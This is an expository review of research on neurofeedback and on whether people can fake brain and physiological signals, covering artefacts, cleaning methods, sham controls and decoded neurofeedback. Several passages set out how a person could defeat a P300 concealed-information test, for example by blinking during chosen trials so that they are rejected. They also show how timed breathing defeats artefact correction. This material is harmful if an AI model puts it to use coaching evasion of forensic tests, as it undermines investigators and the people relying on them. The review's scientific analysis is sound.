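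Some people use their breathing to control a neurofeedback signal. Marxen, Jacob and colleagues (2016), in *Amygdala Regulation Following fMRI-Neurofeedback without Instructed Strategies*, told participants to control the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, by purely mental means and to breathe normally. Of the 32 people in the analysis, 13 nevertheless listed body tension or breathing among their most successful strategies. One of the four best performers mentioned "sharp breathing" as a way to lower the signal. This person's breathing differed greatly between the two conditions, yet the scan showed no brain-wide change. Another of the four changed their breathing less but showed widespread changes in the brain. Across the group, people with larger breathing differences controlled the signal better, but a few extreme cases produced that correlation.

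Other studies have found no such problem. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training*, analysed data from 59 people who tried to control a reward-related region in the midbrain and were told not to change their breathing. Neither breathing nor heart rate variability correlated significantly with the region's activity, although the researchers had these measurements for only some participants. Connectivity may be more vulnerable than the activity of a single region, because breathing can make activity in many regions rise and fall together.

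Most real-time fMRI neurofeedback studies don't report the recordings needed to check whether breathing or heartbeat affected the signal. Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, reviewed 227 studies and found that only 18.1% mentioned recording either one. In total, 31.3% reported any attempt to deal with these influences during training, and some of those only told people to breathe steadily. Studies with and without such measures reported similar success in controlling the BOLD signal (d = 0.73 and 0.68). This could mean that breathing matters little or, as the reviewers suggested, that people may have been controlling their breath in uncorrected studies and their brain activity in corrected ones. The studies differ too much for this comparison to show which explanation is right.

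### What cleaning removes and what it leaves

The simplest defence is to filter out certain frequencies. Removing everything above 20 Hz eliminates most muscle activity, but also the gamma rhythm and part of beta. It does not remove blinks, which are as slow as the P300. In fMRI, a filter cannot separate changes in carbon dioxide during rest from the BOLD fluctuations that researchers want to keep, because the two are about as slow as each other.

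Independent component analysis (ICA) takes a different approach. It treats the voltage at each electrode as a weighted sum of hidden sources:

voltage = a₁ × source 1 + a₂ × source 2 + …

An algorithm separates the recording into sources whose activity is as statistically independent as possible. Researchers or software then decide which sources look like eyes or muscles, remove them and add the rest back together. Power tends to decline less at high frequencies in muscle sources than in brain sources. If a source mixes brain and muscle activity, keeping it leaves some contamination and removing it loses some of the brain signal.

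Pope and colleagues compared cleaned recordings with recordings made while the same people were paralysed. They also tested canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which separates sources in another way, and used a trained classifier to sort them. The Laplacian in the table estimates the current flowing out through the scalp under each electrode by comparing that electrode's signal with its neighbours'.

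| Method | Beta, 13–30 Hz | Gamma, 30–100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | Clean at nearly all electrodes | Still heavily contaminated |
| CCA with classifier | Mostly clean | Still heavily contaminated |
| Laplacian alone | Clean near the centre | Clean near the centre, contaminated near muscles |
| CCA with classifier, then Laplacian | Nearly clean everywhere | Nearly clean everywhere |

The best combination works well, but these calculations used about 115 electrodes, and Pope and colleagues recommended at least 64. A light headset for use at a desk has far fewer. The volunteers were also resting, so the comparison does not show how well the methods work when someone tenses a muscle at chosen moments.

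Extra sensors can reveal muscle activity or breathing, as movement sensors do in a polygraph test, but using them to correct a signal is harder. A typical correction assumes that

signal = a × task + b × breathing + noise

and subtracts the breathing term. If a person holds their breath every time the display tells them to raise the signal, task and breathing change together and the analysis cannot tell how much each contributes. It may then leave the false signal in or remove a real one. This correction therefore works worst against the person who times their breathing best.

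Sensors can also fail, as when De Riedmatten and colleagues measured carbon dioxide through a tube at the nose, which gives unreliable readings when people breathe through the mouth. After excluding scans with too much movement, they discarded 22 of the remaining 85 because the carbon dioxide readings were poor or people had not followed the breathing task properly. They were testing a kind of fMRI that tracks the movement of water in tissue rather than blood oxygen. Breathing hardly affected it, but its signal is weaker relative to the noise than that of blood-oxygen fMRI.

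Global signal regression needs no sensors. Weiss's group applied it during training in a follow-up study, *Feasibility of training the dorsolateral prefrontal-striatal network by real-time fMRI neurofeedback*. Without it, they found a link between breathing and connectivity in 21 of 28 runs. Using it left far fewer links, but some remained. Critics object that the method can remove real brain activity and create artificial negative correlations.

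### A dispute over gamma and pain

*EEG-Neurofeedback Targeting Gamma Oscillations at the Parieto-Occipital Region Reduces Pain Perception*, published with its reviews in eLife in 2026, shows how hard it is to rule out muscle activity as a source of gamma power. Researchers randomly assigned 88 healthy people to see either their own gamma power (30–60 Hz), recorded towards the back of the head, or the previous participant's. Participants received painful laser pulses. In the half of the sample tested later, the researchers also recorded one muscle channel at the back of the neck. It did not correlate with gamma power at the scalp electrode, which they took as evidence against muscle contamination.

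One reviewer replied that a single neck channel cannot rule out muscle activity, because the face and other muscles also produce gamma. Changes in posture, facial tension, breathing or arousal might have contributed. The recordings from paralysed volunteers support this objection, since they showed that muscle activity was prominent above 30 Hz across the whole scalp.

Reviewers also objected to the selection of participants for the main analysis, which included only the 23 of 44 people in the real-feedback group whose gamma power had risen. If gamma power had drifted at random, about half would have met this criterion. If muscle tension raised the signal, the criterion also selected people who tensed more. Tension alone would not explain why these people felt less pain, but effort or distraction might explain both the tension and the reduced pain.

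The researchers answered that many people never learn neurofeedback, so they wanted to know whether those who succeed feel less pain. They agreed to report the full sample, remove causal claims and acknowledge that the neck channel gives only limited control. More muscle sensors and a Laplacian analysis would test the objection better than the existing data.

### Choosing which trials count

When researchers can't clean a recording, they often discard the affected data. This works if blinks and movements are accidental, but a person who can spoil a trial on purpose can choose which trials the researchers reject.

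Weiss and colleagues, for example, stopped updating the display when too many recent scans contained head movement, and excluded any run in which movement affected more than 20% of the scans. These rules are sensible for honest participants, but a person could exploit them by moving when the thermometer was high, to keep it there, or by moving throughout a run that was going badly, to get it excluded. The researchers did not report anyone doing this.

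Selectively spoiling trials could reverse the verdict on the thief from the P300 example, who failed with about 93 of 100 resampled differences above zero. Suppose there are four irrelevant trials for every probe trial, all equally noisy, and the thief blinks during half of the probe trials. The examiner rejects those trials, which makes the probe average less reliable. The average difference stays at 3 microvolts, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.7, so only about 87 of 100 differences are above zero. This is below the 90 required for a fail, so the thief passes even though the brain responses are unchanged.

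An examiner could notice that most of the rejected trials involve the probe. But if the thief spoils half of all the trials, the count falls to about 86 and the rejection rates are the same for every item. A better defence is to continue the test until each item has a fixed number of clean trials, although this takes longer and lets an uncooperative person prevent a verdict. This defence also fails if people can feel when an item has caught their attention and blink only then, because the remaining clean trials will have the weakest responses.

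## Learning to control a signal through feedback

People cannot feel the strength of their alpha rhythm or the blood flow in their midbrain, so they need neurofeedback to know whether an attempt to change either one is working. Many experiments have found that a signal moved in the desired direction during training, but far fewer have shown that the feedback caused the change.

### The feedback loop

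A neurofeedback system repeats the same steps every few seconds, or up to ten times a second. Grosselin, Breton and colleagues (2021), in *Alpha activity neuromodulation induced by individual alpha-based neurofeedback learning in ecological context*, used a headset that worked like this:

1. Two electrodes towards the back of the head record the EEG.
2. Once a second, software isolates the frequencies within 1 Hz of the person's own alpha frequency and calculates their amplitude, A.
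3. The software compares A with a lower limit, m, and an upper limit, M, both based on a 30-second recording from the start of the session.
4. Headphones play a sound that gets quieter as A rises.
5. The person keeps doing what seemed to work, or tries something else.

When the amplitude A is between the limits m and M, the volume is (M − A)/(M − m) of its maximum. With illustrative limits of 4 and 12 microvolts, an amplitude of 6 gives three quarters of the full volume and 10 gives one quarter. The sound is loudest below m and silent above M. The software also played the sound at full volume whenever it judged the recording too noisy, so clenching the jaw should have produced the worst possible feedback.

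Other systems give a reward only when the signal crosses a threshold. In *Operant conditioning of motor cortex neurons reveals neuron-subtype-specific responses*, rats saw a light brighten as one of their neurons fired faster. They earned a reward when the firing rate stayed at least two standard deviations above its earlier level for three quarters of a second. The animal gets most of its rewards for random fluctuations if the threshold is too low, and hardly any rewards to learn from if it is too high.

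The learner has to work out which thoughts change the signal, which can be very slow. Suppose one mental strategy raises the signal by a fifth of a standard deviation more than another. A person would have to try each about 200 times before the average difference was twice its standard error. At 30 seconds per attempt, those 400 attempts would take over three hours. If the difference were a full standard deviation, eight attempts at each would be enough. In a scanner, the display also lags several seconds behind the thought, so someone who switches strategies quickly may credit the wrong one.

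One common theory treats this as reinforcement learning, in which people update their opinion of a strategy after each attempt:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (feedback − old expectation)

The term in brackets is the surprise, which should shrink as people learn what their strategies achieve. Hellrung and colleagues looked for this in people learning to raise activity in the midbrain, using the moment-to-moment change in the midbrain signal as a proxy for surprise. Early in training, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex was related to these changes. The relation weakened most in people who later controlled the midbrain best without feedback. This fits the theory, although the analysis used a lenient statistical threshold.

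### Sham feedback and tests without feedback

A signal can rise during training because people relax, get tired, concentrate or, as in the connectivity experiment described earlier, breathe differently. Researchers therefore give some participants sham feedback, which doesn't depend on the brain activity being trained. The reasoning is simple:

- change with real feedback = learned control + everything else
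- change with sham feedback = everything else

Learned control is the change in the signal under real feedback minus the change under sham feedback. In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the experimenters who meet them know who is getting which kind of feedback.

The subtraction works only if everything else is the same in both groups. Sham participants may stop trying if they notice that nothing they do affects the display. Grosselin and colleagues played each sham participant the feedback of a real-feedback participant at the same session, so both groups seemed equally successful. Other researchers base the sham display on a different brain region, which gives people something they can control but may teach them a related skill. Biswas and Ray (2019), in *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect for Participants*, included false feedback in some of each person's trials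 to compare true and false feedback in the same people.

Comparison with a sham group measures what the feedback added, but misses any control people already had. Meissner's participants, for example, changed their pupil size on instructions alone, before any training. An examiner has to worry about both this untrained control and control learned through feedback.

Researchers also run transfer tests, in which people try to control the signal without feedback. These tests matter for faking because no examiner will show a suspect the reading. They also remove any effect of the display itself. For example, watching a thermometer climb is pleasant, which could itself raise activity in the brain's reward system when that is what the thermometer is supposed to measure.

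### Single neurons in monkeys

The clearest evidence that feedback can produce control comes from animals with electrodes in their brains. Eberhard Fetz's *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969) describes monkeys that received a food pellet when a single neuron in the motor cortex fired fast enough. The monkeys could usually hear or see how fast it was firing. After several sessions, they could raise the activity of newly isolated neurons by 50 to 500%.

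Neurons in this area normally fire when the animal moves, so the monkeys might have learned to tense an arm. Fetz and Finocchio tested this in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity* (1971). They held the monkey's arm in a cast and recorded one neuron together with four arm muscles. They sometimes rewarded bursts of firing in the neuron, and sometimes rewarded them only if the muscles stayed quiet. Some neurons and muscles had consistently been active together in several tasks, but the monkeys could activate the neurons without the muscles when the reward required it.

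General excitement might also make a neuron fire faster. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), researchers rewarded two monkeys for controlling one neuron while recording another on the opposite side of the brain. Both neurons' firing changed when the task began. But as the monkeys gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no further significant change, whereas excitement would probably have affected both.

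These experiments show that learned control can be very precise when the feedback is precise. People training with EEG or fMRI get much coarser feedback.

### Heart rate in paralysed rats

In the 1960s, the psychologists Neal Miller and Leo DiCara tested whether rats could learn to control their heart rate without tensing their muscles or changing their breathing. They paralysed the rats with curare, which stops the muscles that move the body but has relatively little effect on the heart, and kept them alive on a ventilator. Whenever a rat's heart rate moved in the chosen direction, the rat received pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain, and in the early experiments the rats learned to control their heart rate this way.

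The effect then disappeared, and according to *Biofeedback and Self-Regulation*, repeated and highly sophisticated attempts failed to bring it back or explain its loss. The Society for Neuroscience's obituary, *Neal Elgar Miller*, describes a long series of small experiments, usually with two to five subjects each, in which Miller searched for the missing variable. He finally concluded that "visceral learning remains an open question".

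The failure removed the main evidence that animals can learn to change their heart rate without using their muscles, but it does not show that feedback cannot change heart rate. The distinction matters more to a physiologist than to someone who wants to beat a test, who can still speed up their heart by changing their breathing. It also matters to the examiner, because indirect control may leave traces in the breathing record.

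*Biofeedback and Self-Regulation* also describes people paralysed by gunshot wounds who learned to raise their very low blood pressure. They had an unusually strong reason to learn because they fainted otherwise. However, awake patients can imagine things, and many can change their breathing, so their success cannot replace the lost result in rats.

### Alpha training and its early critics

Joseph Kamiya reported decades ago that people could learn to control their alpha rhythm through feedback. *Neurofeedback learning modifies the incidence rate of alpha spindles* (Ossadtchi, Shamaeva and colleagues, 2017) describes how well this works as still a matter of debate.

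An early objection was that people with open eyes may raise alpha simply by ignoring what they see. In 1973 Paskewitz and Orne reported that feedback did not raise alpha in people in total darkness. People in a lit room did learn to raise it, but not above their earlier resting level. They seemed to have learned to avoid what normally suppresses alpha.

Biswas and Ray's experiment fits this explanation. They recorded 24 people with their eyes closed and played a tone whose pitch followed their alpha power. The feedback helped people whose alpha would otherwise have faded during the session, but it did not raise alpha above its level before training.

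If feedback can only restore alpha to its normal resting level, a person trying to fake the signal could look relaxed while tense but could not raise alpha above that level. Neither experiment lasted long enough to rule out a larger effect from months of practice.

### Three controlled trials of alpha training

Grosselin and colleagues trained people for longer, giving 25 people real feedback and 23 people sham feedback in 12 weekly sessions of 21 minutes each. Everyone listened to relaxing sounds, such as those of a forest, with their eyes closed, and tried to lower the volume of the feedback sound. Alpha amplitude rose across the sessions with real feedback and fell with sham feedback, and the difference between these trends was significant (p = 0.03). Trends in the neighbouring theta and beta rhythms did not differ significantly between the groups.

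The result is weaker than it first appears. The group with real feedback started with lower alpha than the sham group, though not significantly (p = 0.08), and the two groups ended at about the same level. When the researchers measured each person's progress against their first session, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.077). The headset's manufacturer also took part in the study.

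Twenty-eight of the 48 people trained at home or at work, where nobody could check whether their eyes were closed. Opening the eyes lowers alpha, which makes the sound louder for people with real feedback but not for people with sham feedback. Some people with real feedback may therefore have learned from the sound to keep their eyes shut, without gaining any real new control over their brain activity.

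Both groups became more relaxed and felt increasingly in control. The people with sham feedback had no control over the sound, so feeling in control is poor evidence of actual control.

*Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session* (Maaz, Waroquier and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for real feedback. The researchers asked 60 people to enlarge a circle on a screen with their thoughts, in 24 one-minute trials. The circle followed the participant's own alpha power for half of the group and recordings of other people for the other half. The researchers compared these participants with 32 people from an earlier experiment who had only watched such a circle.

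Alpha rose in all three groups by about 0.02 standard deviations per trial within a block of eight trials. The data were more than 100 times as likely if real and sham feedback raised alpha equally as if they raised it by different amounts. Updating the circle ten times a second instead of once a second made no difference. Alpha also kept rising in all three groups during a final block without feedback.

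Alpha rose just as much in people who had not tried to do anything as in people who had tried to raise it. In those who tried, it continued to rise when the feedback stopped, so without the other groups the training would have looked successful. Maaz and colleagues attributed the increase to spontaneous changes that come with repeating a task.

A double-blind pain experiment published in 2026 found an advantage for real feedback. Before each painful laser pulse, 74 people had 16 seconds to steer a ball on a screen with their alpha rhythm, recorded over the part of the cortex that processes touch. The ball followed current brain activity for 38 of them and old recordings (sham feedback) for the other 36. Everyone also completed a condition in which they only watched the ball. Alpha was higher when people tried to steer than when they watched if the feedback was real (p < 0.001). The increase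 with sham feedback was significantly smaller and not reliable on its own (p = 0.06).

Trying to steer the ball also reduced pain in both groups. Real feedback further reduced how intense the pain felt, but not how unpleasant it was. Much of the relief therefore did not depend on the ball's movement reflecting brain activity.

Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. The pain experiment compared trying with watching and varied their order, so a slow drift in alpha should largely cancel out. Maaz and colleagues measured how alpha changed over time, which is the measure drift affects most. But alpha was also no higher overall in their participants with real feedback than in those with sham feedback, and if anything it was lower. The experiments also recorded from different places on the head, and Grosselin's participants trained for ten times as long as Maaz's.

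Real feedback probably helps some people raise their alpha activity a little, but the effect is so small that a careful experiment with 30 people per group can fail to detect it. Closing the eyes raises alpha much more.

### Training the reward system

Activity in the reward system is an obvious candidate for a signal of approval. The ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small midbrain region whose neurons release dopamine, is an important part of this system. It lies too deep for ordinary EEG to record well, so researchers train people in an fMRI scanner.

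The Mental Elf's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?* describes a trial that Nitzan Lubianiker and colleagues published in 2026. They randomly assigned 85 healthy adults: 34 trained to raise activity in the reward system, 34 trained to raise activity in other brain regions, and 17 received no neurofeedback. Those in training chose their own mental strategies and saw how well these worked. According to Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026), the strategies included recalling a past trip, and people who kept activity high in the ventral tegmental area, part of the reward system, tended to think about good things to come. Both neurofeedback groups learned to raise activity in their target regions.

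After the last session, everyone received a hepatitis B vaccine. People who had raised VTA activity more had a larger increase in antibodies (r = 0.31, 60 people), but average antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups. Raising activity in the control regions was not clearly related to antibodies (r = 0.11), but with so few people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

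The main correlation included 60 people, but only 51 participants were in the reward-training and no-training groups combined, so at least nine must have trained other regions. Differences in VTA activity therefore did not simply reflect who had trained the VTA. If people can raise VTA activity while training another region, a rise does not prove that reward training caused it.

Feedback itself may engage the reward system. Skottnik, Sorger and colleagues (2019), in *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, studied ten people who used inner speech, or imagined movements, sounds or pictures, to bring activity in a suitable brain region to a set level. Although nobody used emotional strategies, the striatum, part of the reward system, was more active when people received feedback than when they practised without it. After a delay,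 it also responded more strongly when they came closer to the target.

This creates a circular problem in reward training. When a person raises the signal, the display shows success, which may raise the signal further. The reading is genuine, but part of it is a response to the display rather than to whatever the person was thinking about. A control group that succeeds at training another region is useful because its members also enjoy their success. A sham group that sees mostly failure would not solve the problem.

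People may also be able to lower midbrain activity. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked 20 young people at risk of gaming addiction to reduce a signal during two sessions. The signal came from the VTA in one group and from an unrelated region in the other, the sham group. The change in VTA activity between sessions differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.02). But the median fell by only 0.07 in the group with real feedback and rose by 0.11 in the sham group, so the difference came at least as much from the sham group's rise as from the other group's fall.

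Afterwards, people watched gaming videos without feedback. The VTA's response to the videos fell more in the group that had received real feedback, but the difference was not significant even with a one-sided test (p = 0.06). Craving fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The training may have taught a useful skill, but the experiment was too small to establish that it did.

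### People who do not learn

Neurofeedback does not work for everyone. Robineau, Meskaldji and colleagues (2017), in *Maintenance of Voluntary Self-regulation Learned through Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback*, followed up an experiment in which 14 people tried to make the visual cortex more active on one side of the brain than on the other. Eight learned to do it in three sessions, and six did not.

Such counts depend on what researchers accept as learning. Among Grosselin's participants, alpha rose across the 12 sessions in 20 of the 25 people with real feedback and in 11 of the 23 with sham feedback, who could not have learned anything from it. If non-learners' alpha rises as often as the sham group's did, about 60% of the real-feedback group learned, rather than the 80% whose alpha rose. This estimate is very rough because each group had only about two dozen people.

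Picking out the "learners" after training also has the same selection problem as the gamma and pain experiment. A better test is whether the same people succeed again on another day.

Hellrung and colleagues studied feedback training of the midbrain, analysing data from 42 people who had received real feedback and 17 whose display was inverted, so that it fell when midbrain activity rose. Everyone tried to raise the activity by imagining rewards, both during training and in tests without feedback before and after it. The average improvement was close to zero in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly.

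Individual results varied widely around the averages. Among people with real feedback, those whose signal rose more during training also improved more on the test without feedback (a rank correlation of 0.62). The correlation in the inverted group was significantly different, at −0.3. Some people thus seem to have learned from the display, while others did not improve or became worse. People who improved also showed larger increases in regions involved in attention and self-control, so they may have been better at concentrating on the task.

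Motivation and instructions may affect how many people succeed. The paralysed patients learned in order to stay conscious, but a volunteer who fails to enlarge a circle loses nothing. Nobody knows what share of people would learn if their jobs depended on it.

### Control after the feedback stops

For a person who wants to fake a test, lasting control is more useful than a large effect during training. Robineau and colleagues invited their eight successful learners back, and five came. Four of them practised again with feedback three to seven months after the original training. All five tried without feedback nine to 14 months after the original training, and their control did not differ significantly from its level at the end of that training.

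This experiment avoided several of the usual problems. The signal was the difference between the two sides of the visual cortex, so a held breath that raised both sides equally would have had little effect. People had to keep their eyes on a central point and controlled the signal by shifting their attention to one side or imagining moving objects. But the researchers reminded them of their strategies before the return visits, and with five people, the experiment could have detected only a large loss of control. The result also gives no information about the six people who never learned.

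Evidence from the midbrain is less consistent. Hellrung and colleagues cited an experiment by MacInnes and colleagues in which people as a group kept some control of the VTA without feedback. The two studies that Hellrung and colleagues combined found little such effect on average. The difference may be due to the training, the instructions or chance.

People who train may also learn to judge their own performance. In *Online self-evaluation of fMRI-based neurofeedback performance*, Muñoz-Moldes, Tursic and colleagues (2024) asked eight people to imagine drawing intensely enough to bring activity in a movement-related brain area to one of two target levels. After each attempt, participants guessed their score before seeing it. Their guesses became more accurate over three sessions, and knowledge of their earlier scores could not fully explain the improvement. However, their confidence in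 a guess did not track how accurate it was.

This may help explain how people can still control the signal without a display. A person who has learned roughly what a high reading feels like can correct a weak attempt. They may not need to sense the brain activity itself, since noticing how vividly they are imagining the drawing could be enough.

### Limits on what the brain can learn

Some patterns of activity seem to be much easier to learn than others. In an experiment that Sadtler and colleagues published in 2014, monkeys moved a cursor using the activity of about 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in the motor cortex. The activity of these neurons was correlated, and about ten numbers could describe most of the activity they shared. Each number stood for a set of neurons whose activity rose and fell in a fixed proportion.

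For example, suppose two neurons always speed up and slow down their firing together. A monkey can learn that fast firing in both now moves the cursor left instead of right, because it already produces that pattern. But if the cursor moves only when one neuron speeds up and the other slows down, the monkey has to produce a pattern it normally never does.

Sadtler and colleagues changed the link between monkeys' neurons and a cursor in two ways. The monkeys usually regained good control within a few hours when the new link relied on existing patterns of neural activity, but made little progress when it required new ones. However, Oby and colleagues found in 2019 that monkeys could develop new patterns over several days of gradual training.

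The order of the patterns is also hard to change. In an experiment Oby and colleagues reported in 2025, monkeys had to reverse the natural sequence of activity in their motor cortex. They could not do it, even though they already produced the individual patterns and the display showed them what was required.

Results from people are consistent with this, although they test it less directly. Ossadtchi and colleagues found that alpha power rose significantly over two days of training. Alpha comes in short bursts, and these became more frequent but not longer or stronger, so people were producing an existing pattern more often. Robineau's participants likewise produced brain activity that already occurs whenever a person attends to one side.

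Someone who wants to imitate a mental state would therefore do best to find a thought that already produces similar activity. But most neurofeedback displays and many decoders reduce the recording to a single number, which many different patterns of activity can produce, so the person needs only one pattern that they can already make. A decoder that checks how activity develops over time should be harder to fool, if the limits found in monkey motor cortex also apply to the signals it reads.

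## Learning from feedback without knowing it

The people in those experiments knew they were supposed to change a signal. People can also learn to change one without knowing that the change is rewarded, and asking them about it may then reveal nothing.

### An invisible thumb twitch

Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) gave the classic demonstration in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*. They attached electrodes to the left hands of people listening to music, amplified the voltage a million times and watched it on a meter. For each person, they chose a thumb twitch that was too small to see, produced 1 to 3 microvolts and occurred at most once every minute or two. Then they played a loud hum over the music. For an hour, whenever the experimenter saw the chosen twitch on the meter, he pressed a key that silenced the hum for 15 seconds, or postponed it for 15 seconds if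 it was already off.

Twenty-four adults took part, but the researchers lost half of the recordings to equipment failure, interference and people who could not sit still. The other 12 had different information about the experiment:

- Three believed that it was about the effect of noise on body tension, and that they only had to listen.
- Three knew that some invisibly small response would stop the hum, and tried to find it.
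- Three knew that the response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb.
- Three knew about the thumb and could also watch a meter for the first half hour.

Ten of the 12 participants twitched more and more often. The three who thought they were only listening seemed astounded to learn that they had controlled the noise. Of the three searching for the response, two soon gave up, but their twitches increased anyway. The third claimed to have found it, and described subtle rowing movements with both hands, tiny wriggles of both ankles, a slight shift of the jaw to the left, and breathing out.

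The two people who did not learn both knew about the thumb. They kept twitching it deliberately, which left little chance for the small twitches that counted. The three people who had a meter silenced the hum far more often than anyone else, even after the researchers took the meter away. The original article does not support the claim in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, that all four groups performed similarly.

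The experiment was small and had no control group for whom the hum stopped at random. An hour of unpleasant noise may make people tense, which could increase twitching without any learning. The experimenter also judged by eye which needle movements counted.

Some psychologists doubted that people can learn this way. The same blog post quotes Brewer, who argued in 1974 that conditioning in humans works through higher mental processes. Brewer's view is hard to rule out because a person can be wrong about what earns the reward and still have a deliberate method that works. The person who made rowing movements, for example, may well have produced the right twitch by moving both hands.

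### How decoded neurofeedback works

*Neurofeedback: potential for abuse and regulatory frameworks in the United States* (2024) distinguishes between people who know they are receiving neurofeedback but not what it trains, and people who do not know they are receiving it. Most of the recent evidence concerns the first group, and much of it comes from a method called decoded neurofeedback.

Ordinary fMRI neurofeedback usually rewards the overall activity of a brain region. Decoded neurofeedback rewards a pattern spread across many voxels, some more active than usual and some less. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, used it with ten people:

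1. People judged whether a striped patch, partly hidden by visual noise, was tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees.
2. They looked at such patches in a scanner while the researchers recorded V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process what the eyes see. A decoder learned each person's activity pattern for each tilt.
3. The researchers picked one tilt at random as that person's target and kept it secret.
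4. On five or ten further days, people lay in the scanner without seeing any patches. The researchers asked them to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to enlarge a green disc.
5. The disc appeared six seconds later. Its size depended on how probable the decoder considered the target tilt, given the person's brain activity. Larger discs earned more money.
6. People repeated the visual test from the first step.

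In a hypothetical example, the decoder gives the target tilt a probability of 50% and the other two tilts probabilities of 30% and 20%, so the disc reaches about half its full size. With brain activity unrelated to any tilt, the disc would average one third of its full size.

A person could not easily enlarge the disc by holding their breath. The decoder multiplied each voxel's activity by a weight and added up the results. The positive and negative weights were about evenly balanced, so a rise in activity across the whole area would largely cancel out.

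The decoder's estimates for the target tilt stayed around chance for the first 30 trials. They were reliably above chance over the whole training, and people had begun to improve on the first day. After training, people were better at recognising the target tilt, but not at recognising the other two. Practice or motivation should have helped with all three, so this is good evidence that the feedback taught something specific, although the improvement was significant at only one of the four noise levels.

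### Did they really not know?

After the final test, Shibata and colleagues asked people what the size of the disc had meant, and nobody gave an answer that was close to correct. They then explained that the size had reflected one of the three tilts and asked people to pick which one. The choices were no more accurate than guessing.

This check could have missed a few people who knew the correct tilt. The published statistic (χ² = 0.20) corresponds to a split of four, three and three, so three or four of the ten people chose correctly. At least seven would have had to choose correctly for the result to be distinguishable from guessing. If four people had known the answer and the other six had guessed, we would expect only six correct choices.

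The check also could not show whether people had a useful strategy but misunderstood why it worked. Someone who noticed that the disc grew when they imagined a staircase might have produced the right pattern without realising that the slope mattered. This hardly matters for faking, because the signal has changed either way.

Researchers also disagree about what changed in the brain. Shibata and colleagues concluded that the early visual cortex had learned, partly because activity in other regions explained less than 5% of the variation in the trained signal. Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, proposed that people made better decisions about what they saw without any lasting change in V1 or V2. Huang attributed the improvement to Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together get stronger. He did not dispute that people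 had learned to produce the pattern.

### Confidence, preference and fear

Later experiments applied the method to states more closely tied to judgement, such as confidence. Cortese and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish high from low confidence. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), ten people spent two days training towards the pattern for high confidence and two days towards the pattern for low confidence, in varying order. The training changed their confidence in their answers in a visual task, but not how often they were right. The researchers had excluded people whose confidence the decoder could not classify well, so the result may not apply to everyone.

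Shibata and colleagues reported a similar experiment on preference for faces in 2016. One group learned to produce a pattern related to liking, and another learned to reduce it. Ratings of faces later rose in the first group and fell in the second. This is particularly relevant to a signal of approval because the training changed people's stated opinions as well as the signal. Asking them what they think of a face would therefore not expose the training.

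Researchers have rewarded people for brain activity that resembled their response to something frightening, without showing them the frightening thing. Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Improving interference control without conflict exposure*, cite an experiment in which this reduced fear even though people did not know the content or purpose of the training. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes an adaptation for trauma patients that rewards activity resembling the response to angry male faces. Patients try to control their brain activity for six seconds, wait about six more, and then see a disc representing their score, which earns them money. They do this 165 times a day for three days.

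The method also works with more abstract content. In *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior*, people who could not read Japanese learned to produce the brain pattern for dogs in connection with Japanese characters. They did not know the pattern was related to dogs, but the training affected their behavior in a later visual search task. In a double-blind experiment published in 2024, 16 people trained to raise or lower a brain pattern related to pain. The researchers concluded that people can learn to lower it, and success was associated with how intense painful stimulation felt afterwards.

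A decoder may not need examples of the target state from the participant being trained. According to *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, researchers can infer the target pattern from other people's scans by mathematically aligning those people's brain activity with the participant's.

These results come from small samples, and many come from overlapping groups of researchers connected with one institute near Kyoto, so independent tests are especially valuable.

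### An independent test with a puzzling result

Zeng and colleagues ran such a test in Xi'an, using fNIRS instead of fMRI. They wanted to improve performance on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. People are slower when the word doesn't match the ink colour, and this slowdown is called the Stroop effect.

Each person's decoder learned to distinguish brain activity during matching words from activity during mismatching words. On three days, people then spent 25 minutes trying to enlarge a disc that grew when their activity resembled the pattern for mismatches. They saw no coloured words during training and could use any mental strategy, but were not supposed to change their breathing, posture or face. The experiment was double-blind, with 20 people in the real-feedback group and 25 in a sham group. The sham group's decoders had learned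 from fewer than half as many examples and were less accurate.

The Stroop effect shrank more in the real-feedback group than in the sham group, both right after training (p = 0.004) and a week later (p = 0.035). But the feedback scores did not differ significantly between the groups. On the last day, they averaged 74 with real feedback and 89 with sham feedback, so the scores give no evidence that people with accurate decoders learned to produce the target pattern better than the others.

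The scores are hard to compare because they came from decoders of different quality, and the sham feedback still depended partly on the person's brain activity. The equipment also had no extra detectors close to the lamps to correct for blood flow in the scalp. The training may have helped people with the Stroop task, but the experiment does not show that learned control of the decoded pattern was the reason.

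### Creating a new category

Decoded neurofeedback usually rewards a pattern that the person already produces in some situation. In *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024), Iordan and colleagues instead tried to create a distinction that people did not yet make. They designed abstract shapes that varied gradually in two features and divided them into two categories with a randomly chosen boundary.

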